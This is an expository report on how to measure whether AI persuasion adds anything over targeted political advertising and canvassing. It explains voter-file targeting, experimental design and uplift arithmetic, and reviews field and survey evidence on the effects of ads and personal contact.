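# Measuring AI persuasion against targeted political advertising and canvassing

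## What would count as an uplift over existing campaign methods?

Political persuasion by AI means using a language model, a program that writes text, to change what people think of a candidate or a policy. The model may produce a static message, which is a text, image or video that is the same for every recipient, or hold an AI conversation, in which it argues for a position and answers what the person types. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) recounts warnings from scholars, governments and technology companies that such systems could manipulate public opinion on a mass scale.

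Campaigns already persuade voters without AI by buying ads aimed at chosen people, testing which ads work and sending workers to knock on doors. The uplift from AI is the extra persuasion a campaign gets by using it instead of the best existing method, for the same budget and audience. Measuring that uplift requires knowing what the existing methods are.

### How a targeted ad reaches a voter

In the United States, the process starts with public records. State and local authorities keep voter files, which list each person's name, address, the elections they voted in and, in many places, their party affiliation. Data firms merge these files into a national database, check the addresses against postal records and add purchased data, including property records, estimated income, shopping habits and mobile numbers. Such firms include TargetSmart, which works for Democrats, and Data Trust, which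 helps Republicans, according to Reuters' *How political campaigns use your data in elections*. Advertisers can also buy ready-made audiences from data brokers. Experian offers more than 240 politically relevant ones, according to its *How to use political advertising audiences for campaign targeting*.

The campaign then has to decide whom to contact. Nickerson and Rogers (2014), in *Political Campaigns and Big Data*, describe the scores that analysts calculate for each person in the database. A behaviour score is the probability that someone will vote, donate or volunteer. A support score, usually from 0 to 100, predicts which side someone prefers. A firm produces it by surveying a sample of voters, fitting a statistical model to their answers and applying the model to everyone else. About half the people with a score of 50 back the candidate, and any one of them may hold firm views, so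 the score does not mean that a voter is undecided. Responsiveness scores predict how a person will react to being contacted, which makes them the most useful scores for a campaign trying to persuade people. Nickerson and Rogers consider them difficult to get right, and campaigns need experiments to build them.

Once the campaign has a list, it can upload the email addresses or phone numbers to Facebook. Software first turns each entry into a scrambled code, and Meta, Facebook's owner, then matches the entries with its users, according to Meta's *Targeting by Customer Lists*. An ad shown to the matched users is a list-targeted ad. The campaign learns how many people on its list saw the ad but not which ones.

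The campaign can reach people beyond its list by asking for a lookalike audience. Meta takes a list of at least 100 people and looks for the users in a country who most resemble them. Under the standard settings in Meta's *Lookalike Audiences*, the advertiser gets either the most similar 1% of people or the top 5%, which gives more reach but a looser match. *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (Sapiezynski, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) points out that Meta does not publish its definition of similarity. Advertisers can also narrow an audience by place, age or interests, and can use any of these tools to exclude people.

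Targeting rules differ considerably between platforms. In January 2022 Facebook removed targeting options that refer to political affiliation, race, religion and similar subjects, but it does not limit political advertisers to a few permitted criteria. Google's *Political content* policy limits election advertisers to targeting by location, age, gender and the context in which the ad appears, so they cannot target an uploaded voter list. In the European Union, Google no longer accepts political ads at all, apart from some official notices. The best existing method therefore depends on where the campaign is.

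A voter in the target audience may not see the ad. Bär, Corso and colleagues (2026) explain in *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media* that the advertiser sets the audience, timing and budget, and an algorithm picks the users predicted to engage. Each time someone opens Facebook or Instagram, Meta holds an instant auction for the ad space. According to The Keyword's *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram*, each ad's score depends on the advertiser's bid, the likelihood that the user will engage with the ad, and the ad's quality and relevance. The highest bidder can therefore lose to an advertiser whose ad the user is more likely to click.

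Few campaigns can afford to reach everyone in their chosen audience, so the algorithm in effect selects a smaller audience within it, based partly on the ad itself. *Ad Delivery Algorithms* (2019) attributes political skews in delivery to this optimisation, reporting that an ad's content can affect which side receives it when Facebook has information about users' political leanings. This makes it harder to tell which ads work. If a campaign runs two ads and the second gets more clicks, the reason may be that they went to different people.

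Clicks are a poor guide to persuasion. In MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, MIT professor David Rand explains that a platform advertising widgets can find out whether a user bought one and improve its targeting, but reliable information about attitudes and votes is much harder to get.

Many campaigns therefore test their ads before they spend most of the money. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure at Swayable, a testing company that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns hire. The campaign uploads several videos and specifies the population it cares about. Swayable recruits people online and randomly shows each person either one of the ads or an unrelated public service announcement. It then asks how likely they are to vote for the candidate, on a scale from 0 to 10. The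 campaign can put its budget behind whichever video did best. Swayable tested ads in 20 of the 36 House races that the Cook Political Report, an election forecaster, rated as toss-ups before the 2022 election. In a close American race, AI therefore often has to beat an ad that has already outperformed several others in testing.

"Targeting" here covers both choosing an audience for a general message and matching a message to its recipient. Druckman (2023), in *Persuasive Political Targeting*, uses the term only for matching the message, its source or its setting to some feature of the recipient. Microtargeting here means using data about individuals to decide who sees which political message. A language model might help with the matching, since it can write a new version for every reader, but it does not by itself deliver the message to them.

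Canvassing is the main alternative to paid media. Staff or volunteers visit addresses on a list, knock, and talk with whoever answers about a candidate or an issue. Unlike a static message, a canvasser can respond to what the voter says, but every conversation takes up a worker's time and many people don't answer the door.

### How researchers measure persuasion

People who have seen a candidate's ads differ from people who have not. They may live in a more competitive district, follow politics more, or already like the candidate. Comparing the two groups would mix up the effect of the ads with these differences. A randomised experiment avoids this problem by assigning people by chance to a treatment group, which receives the message, or a control group, which does not. With enough people, the groups are alike on average, so a later difference between them is evidence of the message's effect.

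The treatment effect is the average difference in outcome between people randomly given the message and people randomly not given it. If 45% of the treatment group supports a policy and 40% of the control group does, the effect is 5 percentage points (pp). This is a net figure, so the message may have persuaded five people in every hundred to support the policy, or persuaded eight and turned three others against it. Telling these cases apart requires further analysis, but the net figure is the one that matters to a campaign counting votes.

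The control group often gets a placebo, an unrelated video or chat, so that only the persuasive content differs between the groups. In canvassing, a placebo also helps researchers account for people who don't answer the door. Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon (2017), in *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes*, recommend that canvassers visit the control group too, with an unrelated appeal. Researchers can then exclude people who didn't answer from both groups and compare voters who heard the political message with those who heard the unrelated appeal.

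Experiments also differ in whether they measure persuasion, which changes the side a person favours, or mobilisation, which gets people who already favour a side to vote. The two call for different audiences. Reuters gives the example of a candidate who would not waste persuasive Facebook ads on staunch supporters but might text them a reminder to vote. Nickerson and Rogers note that mobilisation can backfire if it brings out people who support the opponent. A voter who switches from one of two candidates to the other changes the margin by two votes, while a supporter who votes instead of staying at home changes it by one. Researchers can check turnout directly because public records show who voted. The ballot is secret, so they generally have to measure persuasion by asking people, who may change their survey answers without changing their votes.

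### Receiving and accepting a message

Chen and colleagues base their framework on the two-step account of persuasion that the political scientist John Zaller set out in 1992. A voter must first receive a message and can only then accept or reject it, so even a superb argument can't persuade voters who never read it.

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure how far a message moves people who take it in. Participants have agreed to take part, usually for pay, and the study requires them to watch the video or hold the chat, a design known as forced exposure. Outside a study, people skip ads and close doors, so campaigns spend heavily on paid advertising, phone banks and door-knocking to increase their reach, which is the number of people who take in a message when nobody makes them.

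Broockman and colleagues give an example that shows how much the first step can matter. Suppose a conversation at the door moves people by 5 percentage points, and canvassers manage to speak with 20% of the people on their list. The average effect across the whole list is then 5 × 0.20 = 1 percentage point. The 5 points is the effect on people who can be reached (the complier average causal effect), and the 1 point is the effect of trying to reach everyone (the intent-to-treat effect). A reader who compares one method's complier average causal effect with another's intent-to-treat effect will be badly misled.

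The same example helps explain why forced exposure is so common. Researchers would need about 80,000 completed surveys to detect the 1 pp difference reliably, but 3,200 would be enough if they could treat everyone in the treatment group.

### A formula for uplift

The number of voters that a method persuades is a product of three quantities:

**voters persuaded = people reached × effect per person × share of the effect that lasts**

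The last term is there because opinions drift back. A change that has vanished by election day wins no votes. The uplift is then the result with AI minus the result without it, at the same budget and for the same audience:

**uplift = (reach × effect × lasting share, with AI) − (reach × effect × lasting share, without AI)**

This formula requires the method's effect in ordinary life, among the people it actually reaches. An experiment with forced exposure doesn't measure that, so its result needs to be multiplied by a lab-to-field ratio, the share of the effect that researchers expect to remain outside the study. For an ad, the ratio allows for viewers who look away. People who volunteer to talk politics with a chatbot may also be easier or harder to persuade than typical voters.

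The more persuasive method can still be the worse choice. Suppose a campaign has $120,000 and an audience of two million voters, and can spend the money on either a video ad or inviting people to an AI conversation.

| | Video ad | AI conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost per person reached | $0.12 | $4.80 |
| People reached | 1,000,000 | 25,000 |
| Effect per person | 0.4 pp | 6 pp |
| Share of the effect that lasts | one half | two thirds |
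| Voters persuaded | 2,000 | 1,000 |

The conversation shifts each person 15 times as far as the ad does, and more of the change lasts, so its lasting effect per person is 20 times as large. But it costs 40 times as much per person, so the campaign persuades half as many voters, and the uplift is −1,000. The AI would match the ad if the cost of a conversation fell to $2.40.

A lower price may not be enough, because a campaign cannot always buy more reach. If conversations cost only $1.20, the budget would pay for 100,000 of them and persuade 4,000 people, twice as many as the ad. But if only 30,000 people in the audience are willing to talk to a chatbot, the campaign persuades 1,200 of them for $36,000 and has $84,000 left. A sensible campaign would spend the rest on the video ad, which would reach 700,000 others and persuade 1,400. The total would be 2,600, an uplift of 600 over the ad alone.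 AI still helps in this case, but by far less than its effect per person would suggest, and mostly as an addition to the ads.

### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

The comparisons so far have been between AI and the best method a campaign already has. Much of the disagreement about AI persuasion comes from people who have a different comparison in mind.

One comparison is between AI and nothing, which tests whether AI can change minds at all. Most studies of AI conversations do this by comparing the AI with a placebo. In the first version of the example, the effect is 1,000 voters. That effect is real and worth knowing, but a leaflet or a television ad would also show an effect in this comparison.

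In the same example, comparing AI with the best existing method gives −1,000. This comparison is the relevant one for judging whether AI gives a well-funded campaign, or a hostile government, a power it did not have before. Chen and colleagues argue that without it nobody can say whether language models are a new threat to democracy or one more way of doing what campaigns already do. The result depends on how strong a method the researchers choose for comparison. An AI that is more persuasive than a randomly chosen ad may still be less persuasive than the ad that performed best in testing.

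The third comparison is between AI and whatever it would actually replace, which may not be the best method available. A first-time candidate with the same $120,000 but no consultant or tested video might otherwise spend it on leaflets that persuade 300 people. Switching to AI conversations would persuade 700 more, even though a professional campaign would lose votes by making the same switch. AI could therefore help weak campaigns a great deal even if it adds nothing to strong ones. But a party that replaces good canvassers with a chatbot to save money may persuade fewer people than before, unless it spends the savings well.

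Sometimes no campaign is involved, so there is no budget to hold equal. A voter who asks a chatbot about a ballot measure might otherwise have used a search engine, read an official guide or asked a friend. A persuasion experiment can estimate how much each source would move the voter, but finding out which one the voter would have used requires a different kind of study, one of people's habits.

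## How much do political ads move voters?

The best evidence on political ads in ordinary life comes from an experiment reported in *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026). For six weeks before the 2020 US presidential election, the researchers removed political ads from some users' feeds and compared those users with others who still had the ads in their feeds. The study covered 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. Meta's researchers and outside academics ran it together, but the lead academics controlled the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication.

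### Removing ads from people's feeds

Meta invited a random sample of American adults through their feeds. Participants answered one survey in September and another after the election. Between the surveys, they were randomly assigned to groups, and one group on each platform had all political ads removed. Meta replaced these with other ads, so the total number of ads people saw did not change.

For another group, on Facebook only, the researchers removed just the list-targeted ads. They defined these broadly to include ads aimed at uploaded lists, lookalike audiences and visitors to the advertiser's website. Removing them tests the common worry that personal data makes political ads unusually powerful. People in this group still saw about 10 political ads a week, compared with 23 in the control group, but hardly any presidential ones (0.55 a week instead of 4.7). Participants knew that their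 feeds might change but not that the study concerned ads, so they had little reason to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

The researchers chose nine main outcomes in advance:

- knowledge of the election and the news
- dislike of the other party
- how closely people's opinions followed their party's line
- belief that elections are free and fair
- political participation, such as protesting or donating
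- engagement with political content on the platform
- favourability towards Donald Trump
- turnout
- vote choice

Removing the ads had no detectable effect on any of them, on either platform, once the researchers adjusted for the number of tests. This held in both the surveys and the official records of turnout and donations.

An effect can be real and still too small to detect. Researchers therefore report a 95% confidence interval, a range of effect sizes that are reasonably compatible with the data. For favourability towards Trump, the interval excludes anything above 0.024 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from the average. For self-reported turnout it excludes effects above about 0.7 percentage points. (The article prints this limit as 0.0069 percentage points, but in a study of this size the figure can only be a proportion.)

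Democrats mostly saw ads for Joe Biden and Republicans mostly saw ads for Trump. If both sets of ads worked, removing them would push the two groups' vote choices in opposite directions, and the average might barely change. Allcott and colleagues therefore also estimated how much the Facebook ads helped each user's own party. They found a gain of 2 net votes for every 100 people who saw the ads, with an interval from −0.2 to 4.2. Each person who switches parties changes the net count by two, so this could mean one switcher per 100 people, and at most about two. Either would be valuable to a campaign, since the interval includes effects as large as 30 net votes per $1,000.

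In one result that stood out, people who lost only list-targeted ads voted for Trump at a slightly higher rate than the control group, which would suggest those ads had been helping Biden. The researchers attributed this to chance, with good reason. They ran 27 comparisons (nine outcomes in three treatment groups), so one or two were likely to look significant by luck. Removing all political ads had no such effect, even though most presidential ads were list-targeted. The difference also came mainly from people who would have seen few political ads anyway, and opinions of Trump did not change with it.

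### Most of the ads were not trying to change minds

Allcott and colleagues also recorded which ads the control group saw. Of the presidential ads on Facebook, 46% asked for donations, 26% tried to persuade, 17% collected people's details and 5.5% sold merchandise. Campaigns showed these ads mainly to their own supporters. The strongest partisans saw the most and independents the fewest, and undecided voters saw fewer than decided voters.

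The null result is good evidence that the ads that campaigns bought on Facebook and Instagram had little effect in those weeks, but weaker evidence about what a persuasive ad would do to an undecided voter, because few undecided voters saw one. The experiment also began in late September, after months of campaigning, and its participants could still see ads on television and elsewhere.

### Digital ads for persuadable voters

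Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023) studied a programme that targeted persuadable voters in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*. Acronym, a left-leaning non-profit, spent $8.9 million over eight months in 2020 on digital ads against Trump and for Biden in five battleground states. It chose people with Trump support scores between 30 and 70 and middling turnout scores, and later narrowed the audience to people likely to follow politics less closely or to lack a degree. It withheld the ads from a random control group. The researchers then compared recorded turnout among 1.7 million people in the treatment group and 288,000 in the control group.

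The programme was large enough to answer an old complaint that field experiments test too little advertising to matter. The pollster Mark Mellman likened such experiments to a health study in which "One group ate a single potato chip, the other had none." The people Acronym reached saw its ads an average of 754 times.

Turnout was 0.06 percentage points lower in the treatment group than in the control group. The standard error, which indicates how much an estimate would typically vary if researchers repeated the experiment, was 0.12 points, so the average effect was effectively zero. However, turnout rose by 0.4 points among people leaning towards Biden and fell by 0.3 points among people leaning towards Trump. The researchers chose this comparison after seeing data on early voting but before they had final turnout figures, and the evidence for the difference is not overwhelming.

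These estimates measure the effect of trying to reach people, and Facebook could match only about 60% of the treatment group with its users. Among those it matched, the 0.7-point gap would be roughly 1.2 points. Both groups also saw plenty of other advertising. Acronym accounted for only 0.68% of the money spent on federal races on Facebook in that period, according to *Errata for A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*. Turnout records can't show whether the ads changed anyone's choice of candidate.

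Because individual votes are secret, Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) used official precinct results to measure the effect of online ads in Florida in *Does digital advertising affect vote choice?* Shortly before the 2018 midterm elections, they worked with a Democratic-leaning group that had $60,000 to spend on two gun-control ads. They randomly assigned 210 ZIP codes to receive one of the ads on Facebook and Instagram or neither, then compared the results in 853 voting precincts.

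The ads changed the Democratic share of the vote by −0.04 points, with a standard error of 0.85. Without adjusting for how each precinct had voted in earlier elections, the standard error would have been 2.2 points, as *Errata On Coppock, Green and Porter (2022)* notes. Even the adjusted result is compatible with a gain or loss of about a point and a half. Coppock, Green and Porter therefore combined it with three earlier experiments on digital ads, none of which had found a significant effect alone. The combined estimate was a gain of 0.7 points, give or take 0.4.

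Digital ads have not done much better at raising turnout. *Null Effects of Social Media Ads on Voter Registration* (2023) reports that earlier turnout experiments most often found no effect, and otherwise found effects that were small or appeared only under some conditions.

Ads may do more in local races, where voters have less information. Allcott and colleagues calculate that Facebook ads about incumbents' records in Mexico's 2018 municipal elections produced about 23 votes per 1,000 showings, while the ads in their own study produced less than one. The Mexican estimate has a standard error of 14, so it is only suggestive.

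### Television ads

Television advertising is harder to test because, as The New Republic's *Do Political Ads Even Work* points out, no candidate will go off the air to create a control group. Most of the evidence comes from geographic comparisons. American regulators divide the country into media markets, each made up of several counties, and campaigns buy airtime for a whole market. Similar voters in two neighbouring counties can therefore see very different numbers of ads because a market border runs between the counties.

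Spenkuch and Toniatti (2018), in *Political Advertising and Election Results*, compared such neighbours in the presidential elections from 2004 to 2012. Television ads had almost no effect on turnout but a clear effect on the candidates' vote shares. In similar comparisons for elections from 2000 to 2018, showing 100 more ads than the opponent over the last two months of a presidential race added about 0.02 percentage points to a candidate's vote share. Going from one of the heaviest local disadvantages in advertising to one of the heaviest advantages added only about half a point. The same 100-ad lead added nearly a tenth of a point in a House race and about a third of a point in a race for state treasurer.

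Researchers disagree about whether these effects come from persuasion or from turnout. In Kellogg Insight's *To Rally Your Base, Buy Air Time*, Spenkuch argues that the ads bring out a candidate's existing supporters. He reasons that total turnout would have risen if the ads had drawn independents to the polls. But turnout would also have stayed flat if the ads had persuaded independents who were going to vote anyway. The larger effects in minor races favour persuasion too, because voters know less about those candidates and have weaker opinions to overcome. Hewitt and colleagues also regard persuasion as the main way television ads affect elections.

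The effect of a political ad may not last until election day. Aggarwal and colleagues cite an earlier field experiment in a governor's race, in which television ads had large effects that soon faded.

### Watching an ad in a survey

Other experiments make people watch ads and question them straight afterwards. The most systematic work of this kind is Coppock, Hill and Vavreck's *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020). In each of 29 weeks during the 2016 presidential campaign, the researchers recruited 1,000 or 2,000 Americans through the polling company YouGov. Some watched one or two campaign ads, while the control group watched an ad for car insurance. Altogether, the researchers ran 59 experiments on 49 ads with 34,000 people.

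On average, an ad moved people's rating of a candidate by 0.049 points on a five-point scale in the intended direction. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.7, so the true effect could be zero. The researchers expected this pattern because people can like a candidate a little more without changing their vote.

Hewitt and colleagues analysed many more ads, using campaigns' own tests on the Swayable platform. The 146 experiments covered 617 ads and more than 500,000 participants. A single viewing moved vote choice by an average of 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race, 1.2 points in other 2020 races and 2.3 points in races below the presidency in 2018. The researchers had every experiment on the platform, so campaigns could not have hidden their failures. However, all of the campaigns were on the left.

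The table shows the survey estimates next to the field experiments. The entry for Allcott and colleagues is calculated as if every changed vote were a switch from one side to the other.

| Study | What people received | Outcome | Average effect, in points (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allcott and colleagues | Six weeks of political ads on Facebook | Vote for own party's candidate | 1.0 (−0.1 to 2.1) |
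| Aggarwal and colleagues | Eight months of one group's digital ads | Turnout | −0.06 (−0.30 to 0.17) |
| Coppock, Green and Porter | A short local campaign with two digital ads | Democratic vote share | −0.04 (−1.7 to 1.6) |
| Coppock, Hill and Vavreck | One or two ads in a survey | Voting intention | 0.7 (−0.7 to 2.1) |
| Hewitt and colleagues | One ad in a survey | Vote choice | 0.8 to 2.3, depending on the race |

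### Why survey effects are larger

The survey effects in the table are not much larger than the others, but a survey participant usually watches one ad, while a Facebook user sees dozens. Over the six weeks that Allcott and colleagues studied, the average Facebook user saw 55 more presidential ads for their own party than for the other one. If each had moved votes by 0.7 points, as in the 2016 surveys, the total would have been about 38 points. The study's estimate was about 1 point. A narrower definition of a presidential ad gives 22 extra ads and a predicted total of 15 points, which is still far too high. The comparison is rough because the elections and ads differ, but the gap is too wide for those differences to explain all of it.

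Much of the gap comes from differences in attention. In the 2016 surveys, 91% to 96% of people who had watched a campaign ad remembered seeing one, according to the corrected figures in *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*. In Florida, about ten people skipped the ad for each one who watched it to the end. Acronym's videos counted as viewed if they played for two seconds with at least half the picture on the screen, and only 53% met that standard.

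A survey records opinions within minutes of the ad, before people have had a chance to forget it or hear the other side. Some participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. A second or tenth ad probably adds less than the first, particularly when it repeats the same message to someone who already agrees with it.

For these reasons, Hewitt and colleagues expect the ads in their archive to have much smaller effects in the field. A campaign deciding whether to buy ads should therefore rely on the field results.

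Studies of AI persuasion are usually best compared with the survey results on ads, because most of them also use forced exposure and ask for opinions immediately. Suppose such a study finds that a chatbot moves voting intentions by 4 points. That is five times the 0.8 points from a single forced viewing of a 2020 presidential ad, which was measured under roughly equal conditions. Comparing the chatbot with the null results on Facebook, where conditions were different, would make it seem to have a power that ads lack altogether.

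Comparisons between chatbots and ads should also involve the same type of opinion. Views on an obscure policy are easier to change than views on a presidential candidate, so a chatbot that shifts the former more than an ad shifts the latter is not necessarily more persuasive. For a little-known candidate, the 2.3-point average from the 2018 races is a better standard than the 0.8 points from the presidential race.

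### Could small averages hide large effects?

An ad might have little effect on most people but a large effect on a few. If so, a campaign that could find those few would get far more from its ads than the average effect suggests.

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck designed their experiments to test whether the effects of political ads vary by audience, place and type of ad. They found no large differences between Democrats, Republicans and independents, between battleground states and other states, or between attack ads and positive ones. Democrats responded more to ads for their own side, but Republicans did not.

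The evidence from Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) is a little less consistent than the title of their article implies. They ran four tests of whether effects varied more than chance would produce, and one, on candidate ratings across different groups of voters, found that they did. The article reports a p-value of 0.96 for the matching test on vote choice, which would mean almost no sign of variation. *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* corrects this to 0.0961, much closer to the usual threshold of 0.05. They also estimated that the effects on vote choice varied from ad to ad with a standard deviation of 2 points, so an exceptional ad could have gained nearly 5 points.

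Data from the larger Swayable archive suggest that such an ad is unlikely in a presidential race. Hewitt and colleagues estimated that the standard deviation of effects across ads was 0.3 points for presidential ads, compared with 1.5 points in the 2018 races, where the choice of ad evidently mattered more.

If an ad wins over 0.7% of viewers on balance, it can have converted a larger share only if it also drove other people away. Acronym's programme had opposite effects that cancelled out, but each was less than half a percentage point. Allcott and colleagues looked separately at undecided voters and at people likely to see the most political ads, and found no significant effect on votes in either group. None of these studies rules out a strong effect on people with a particular personality or some other trait that the researchers did not measure, but anyone claiming such an effect would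 need to identify those people and demonstrate it in an experiment.

### Could small effects decide an election?

Political ads could change the result of an election if it is close enough. In a state where five million people vote and the winner leads by 20,000, the result would reverse if just over 10,000 of the winner's supporters, or 0.2% of all voters, switched to the runner-up. None of the experiments on vote choice could reliably detect an effect that small. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck accept that small effects can decide close elections and conclude that campaigns may be right to spend heavily on television.

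In practice both sides advertise, and only the difference between them can change the result. In a very close race, a candidate's blunder, bad weather, or many other things could also make up 0.2% of the vote. If an ad might have decided such a race, that is more because the race was close than because the ad was powerful.

The size of the campaign still matters. Contrary to what some commentators have suggested, Aggarwal and colleagues consider it implausible that Russia's $150,000 of Facebook ads changed turnout enough to swing the 2016 presidential election. Acronym spent about 60 times as much, and its effect on turnout differed by 0.7 percentage points between people leaning toward one candidate and those leaning toward the other.

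## How much do canvassing and other personal contact move voters?

In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) found that canvassing shortly before an election usually does little to change someone's choice between a Democrat and a Republican. Their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact on that choice is zero. If ads fail mainly because people ignore them, canvassing should work much better than ads, because a canvasser talking to someone at the door knows that the message has arrived and a Facebook advertiser does not.

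### The 49 field experiments

Kalla and Broockman started from a list of known studies, circulated it on several mailing lists and asked most of the researchers involved what was missing. They collected 40 studies of canvassing, phone calls, mail, leaflets, television and online ads. Most were randomised experiments, but they also accepted natural experiments and similar designs. They converted the results to percentage points and used each study's average effect, ignoring any subgroups that researchers had picked out afterwards. Where possible, they used the effect on people the campaign had reached.

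Contact in the last two months before a general election had a pooled effect of 0.13 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.29 to 0.55. Kalla and Broockman estimate that this means persuading about one voter in 800, or one in 175 on the most optimistic reading. They also found at least five more experiments that had shown no effect and that nobody had written up, so including unpublished studies probably wouldn't raise the estimate.

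The evidence on conversations was thin. Eight studies of personal contact close to an election gave an average effect of −2 points, with a standard error of 1.7. Kalla and Broockman therefore ran nine more studies in 2015 and 2016 with Working America, the community affiliate of the AFL-CIO union federation. Seven were randomised experiments. The other two provide weaker evidence because they tracked opinions over the final weeks of the 2016 campaign and compared voters who had spoken to canvassers with voters who hadn't.

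Voters in the experiments first joined an online survey with no visible connection to canvassing, then received either a political visit or a placebo visit. The political script was already somewhat tailored to each voter. The canvasser asked which issue mattered most to the voter and whom they planned to vote for, then described the candidates' records on that issue.

In the randomised experiments with opinions measured in the last two months of the 2016 campaign, these visits lowered support by about a quarter of a point, with a standard error of one point. Pooling all the studies of personal contact near an election, old and new, gives a gain of 0.58 points, with an interval from −0.50 to 1.66. Zero is a fair summary, but an effect of about a point per conversation remains possible.

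Working America's canvassers raised support for their candidate by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor and raised turnout in North Carolina by about 2 points in 2016, so poor canvassing does not explain the result. Voters were not tired of visits either, since the vast majority had received no other visit from canvassers trying to persuade them.

### Why early effects fade

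Campaign contact looks more effective when it happens months before the election and researchers measure opinions straight away. Kalla and Broockman found four studies that measured opinions again later, three of which also tested the same kind of contact close to the election. One, which Aggarwal and colleagues mention, is an experiment with television ads in a governor's race. The table gives the effects in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

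| Race | Contact | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured later | Late contact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State legislatures | Mail | 3.0 (1.0) | −0.7 (2.1) | 1.6 (2.2) |
| Governor | Television | 5.4 (1.7) | −0.2 (1.4) | 1.2 (1.8) |
| US Senate, Ohio | Canvassing | 5.9 (2.4) | −0.2 (3.0) | −0.8 (2.1) |
| State legislature, Washington | Canvassing | 5.8 (2.4) | 1.9 (3.4) | Not tested |

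Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that most voters have heard little about the race early in a campaign. A canvasser can tell them something new or remind them of something they care about, and nobody is arguing the other side. By the autumn, the news has reported the same information, the opponent has replied, and most people are following their party. The effect can therefore disappear even if everyone the canvassers persuaded stays persuaded, because the control group has since heard the same arguments.

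Fading is plausible, but only the television experiment clearly shows it by itself. The other three studies are too small, and their later estimates are so uncertain that much of the early effect could have survived. Some of the early effects may also have been due to chance. Working America's canvass for the same Ohio Senate race had no detectable effect in early June, and its August visits did not increase support for the presidential candidate. Across the older studies, early contact had an average effect of 2.1 points, with an interval from −0.2 to 4.5, so even the immediate effect is less certain than Kalla and Broockman's text implies.

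### Primaries, ballot measures and unusual candidates

If party loyalty makes voters hard to move, persuasion should be easier where the ballot gives no party cue. There is good evidence of this for ballot measures, where contact moved votes by 3.2 points on average (interval 1.4 to 5.0), although 12 of the 23 estimates come from one study of mail. The average for primaries is higher, at 4.5 points, but the interval runs from −1.4 to 10.4. In one North Carolina canvass, canvassers talked to voters about the presidential and Senate races, then left leaflets about two others. Support rose by about 9 points (standard error 4) in the nonpartisan race for the state supreme court, and by a statistically uncertain 3.5 points in the partisan race for governor.

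Campaigns have occasionally persuaded people close to a general election too. In Oregon in 2008, a group that supported abortion rights surveyed voters, picked out those who agreed with it and told them by mail that the incumbent Republican senator did not. The mailing raised support for the senator's opponent by 3.9 points. Few candidates will disagree so much with their own supporters, and most voters don't answer the surveys needed to find people who can be persuaded this way.

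Working America instead tried to find persuadable voters by experiment, using its first results in 2016 to choose whom to visit later. In *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters about Candidates and Ballot Measures*, Kalla and Broockman report that this targeting produced an extra 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race and 9.3 in another state's Senate race. Those two races were the successes, but across the four presidential and Senate contests in the academic article where the group used the new targeting, the average effect was only about 0.9 points, with a standard error of 1.

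### Getting people to vote

Canvassers are better at getting people to vote than at getting them to change sides. Mann and Haenschen, in *A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience*, reanalysed 240 American field experiments on turnout. They separated midterm and presidential elections from other elections, such as primaries and local contests, because reminders to vote have less effect when an election is already getting a lot of attention.

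The estimates for canvassing and live calls are effects on people who were reached, while those for mail and texts cover everyone on the list. To make them comparable, the last column multiplies the canvassing and call estimates by the contact rates that Mann and Haenschen consider realistic: 25–30% at the door, 10–12% for volunteer callers and 6% for paid callers. The 6% figure comes from telephone surveys, so it is only a guide.

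| Method | Effect in midterm and presidential elections, in points (95% interval) | Effect in other elections (95% interval) | Effect across the whole list, midterm and presidential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canvassing | 3.05 (1.20 to 4.90) | 4.58 (2.97 to 6.18) | 0.8 to 0.9 |
| Volunteer calls | 2.28 (1.12 to 3.43) | 3.62 (1.51 to 5.74) | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Paid calls | 0.74 (0.31 to 1.17) | 1.66 (0.89 to 2.43) | 0.04 |
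| Social-pressure mail | 1.38 (0.31 to 2.45) | 2.45 (1.67 to 3.23) | 1.4 |
| Ordinary mail | 0.28 (0.13 to 0.43) | 0.46 (0.26 to 0.66) | 0.3 |
| Unsolicited texts | 0.22 (0.05 to 0.39) | 0.58 (0.37 to 0.79) | 0.2 |

Social-pressure mail appeals strongly to the norm of voting, for example by telling recipients that whether they vote is public record. Across everyone on a target list, it raises turnout more than canvassing does, because canvassers would have to reach more than 45% of their targets to match it. That conclusion is based on only five experiments in major elections. The letters can also provoke a backlash against the sender.

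Texts to people who have signed up to hear from an organisation seem to do better than unsolicited ones, with an average effect of 0.68 points. The article gives an interval of 0.05 to 1.41, but this omits a minus sign. The lower limit is −0.05 in *Supplemental Materials for A Meta-Analysis of Voter Mobilization Tactics by Electoral Salience* (Mann and Haenschen, 2024), so the interval includes zero.

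All of these experiments date from 2017 or earlier, and many of the canvassing studies are much older. People have since become harder to reach by phone and at the door. Only texting has a useful later check. VoteAmerica's *2018 Cold SMS Overview* reports an effect of 0.26 points for a large programme in the 2018 midterms, close to the pooled figure. Presidential elections are poorly covered, with only 40 of the 240 experiments. In those elections, mail raised turnout by an average of 0.05 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

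Contact rates also vary between cities. J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, describes a canvass in six cities that reached between 14% and 45% of households. In *Getting Out the Vote Is Tougher Than You Think*, Gerber and Huber treat a 25% contact rate as typical and conclude that a canvass raises turnout among everyone on its list by one percentage point or less.

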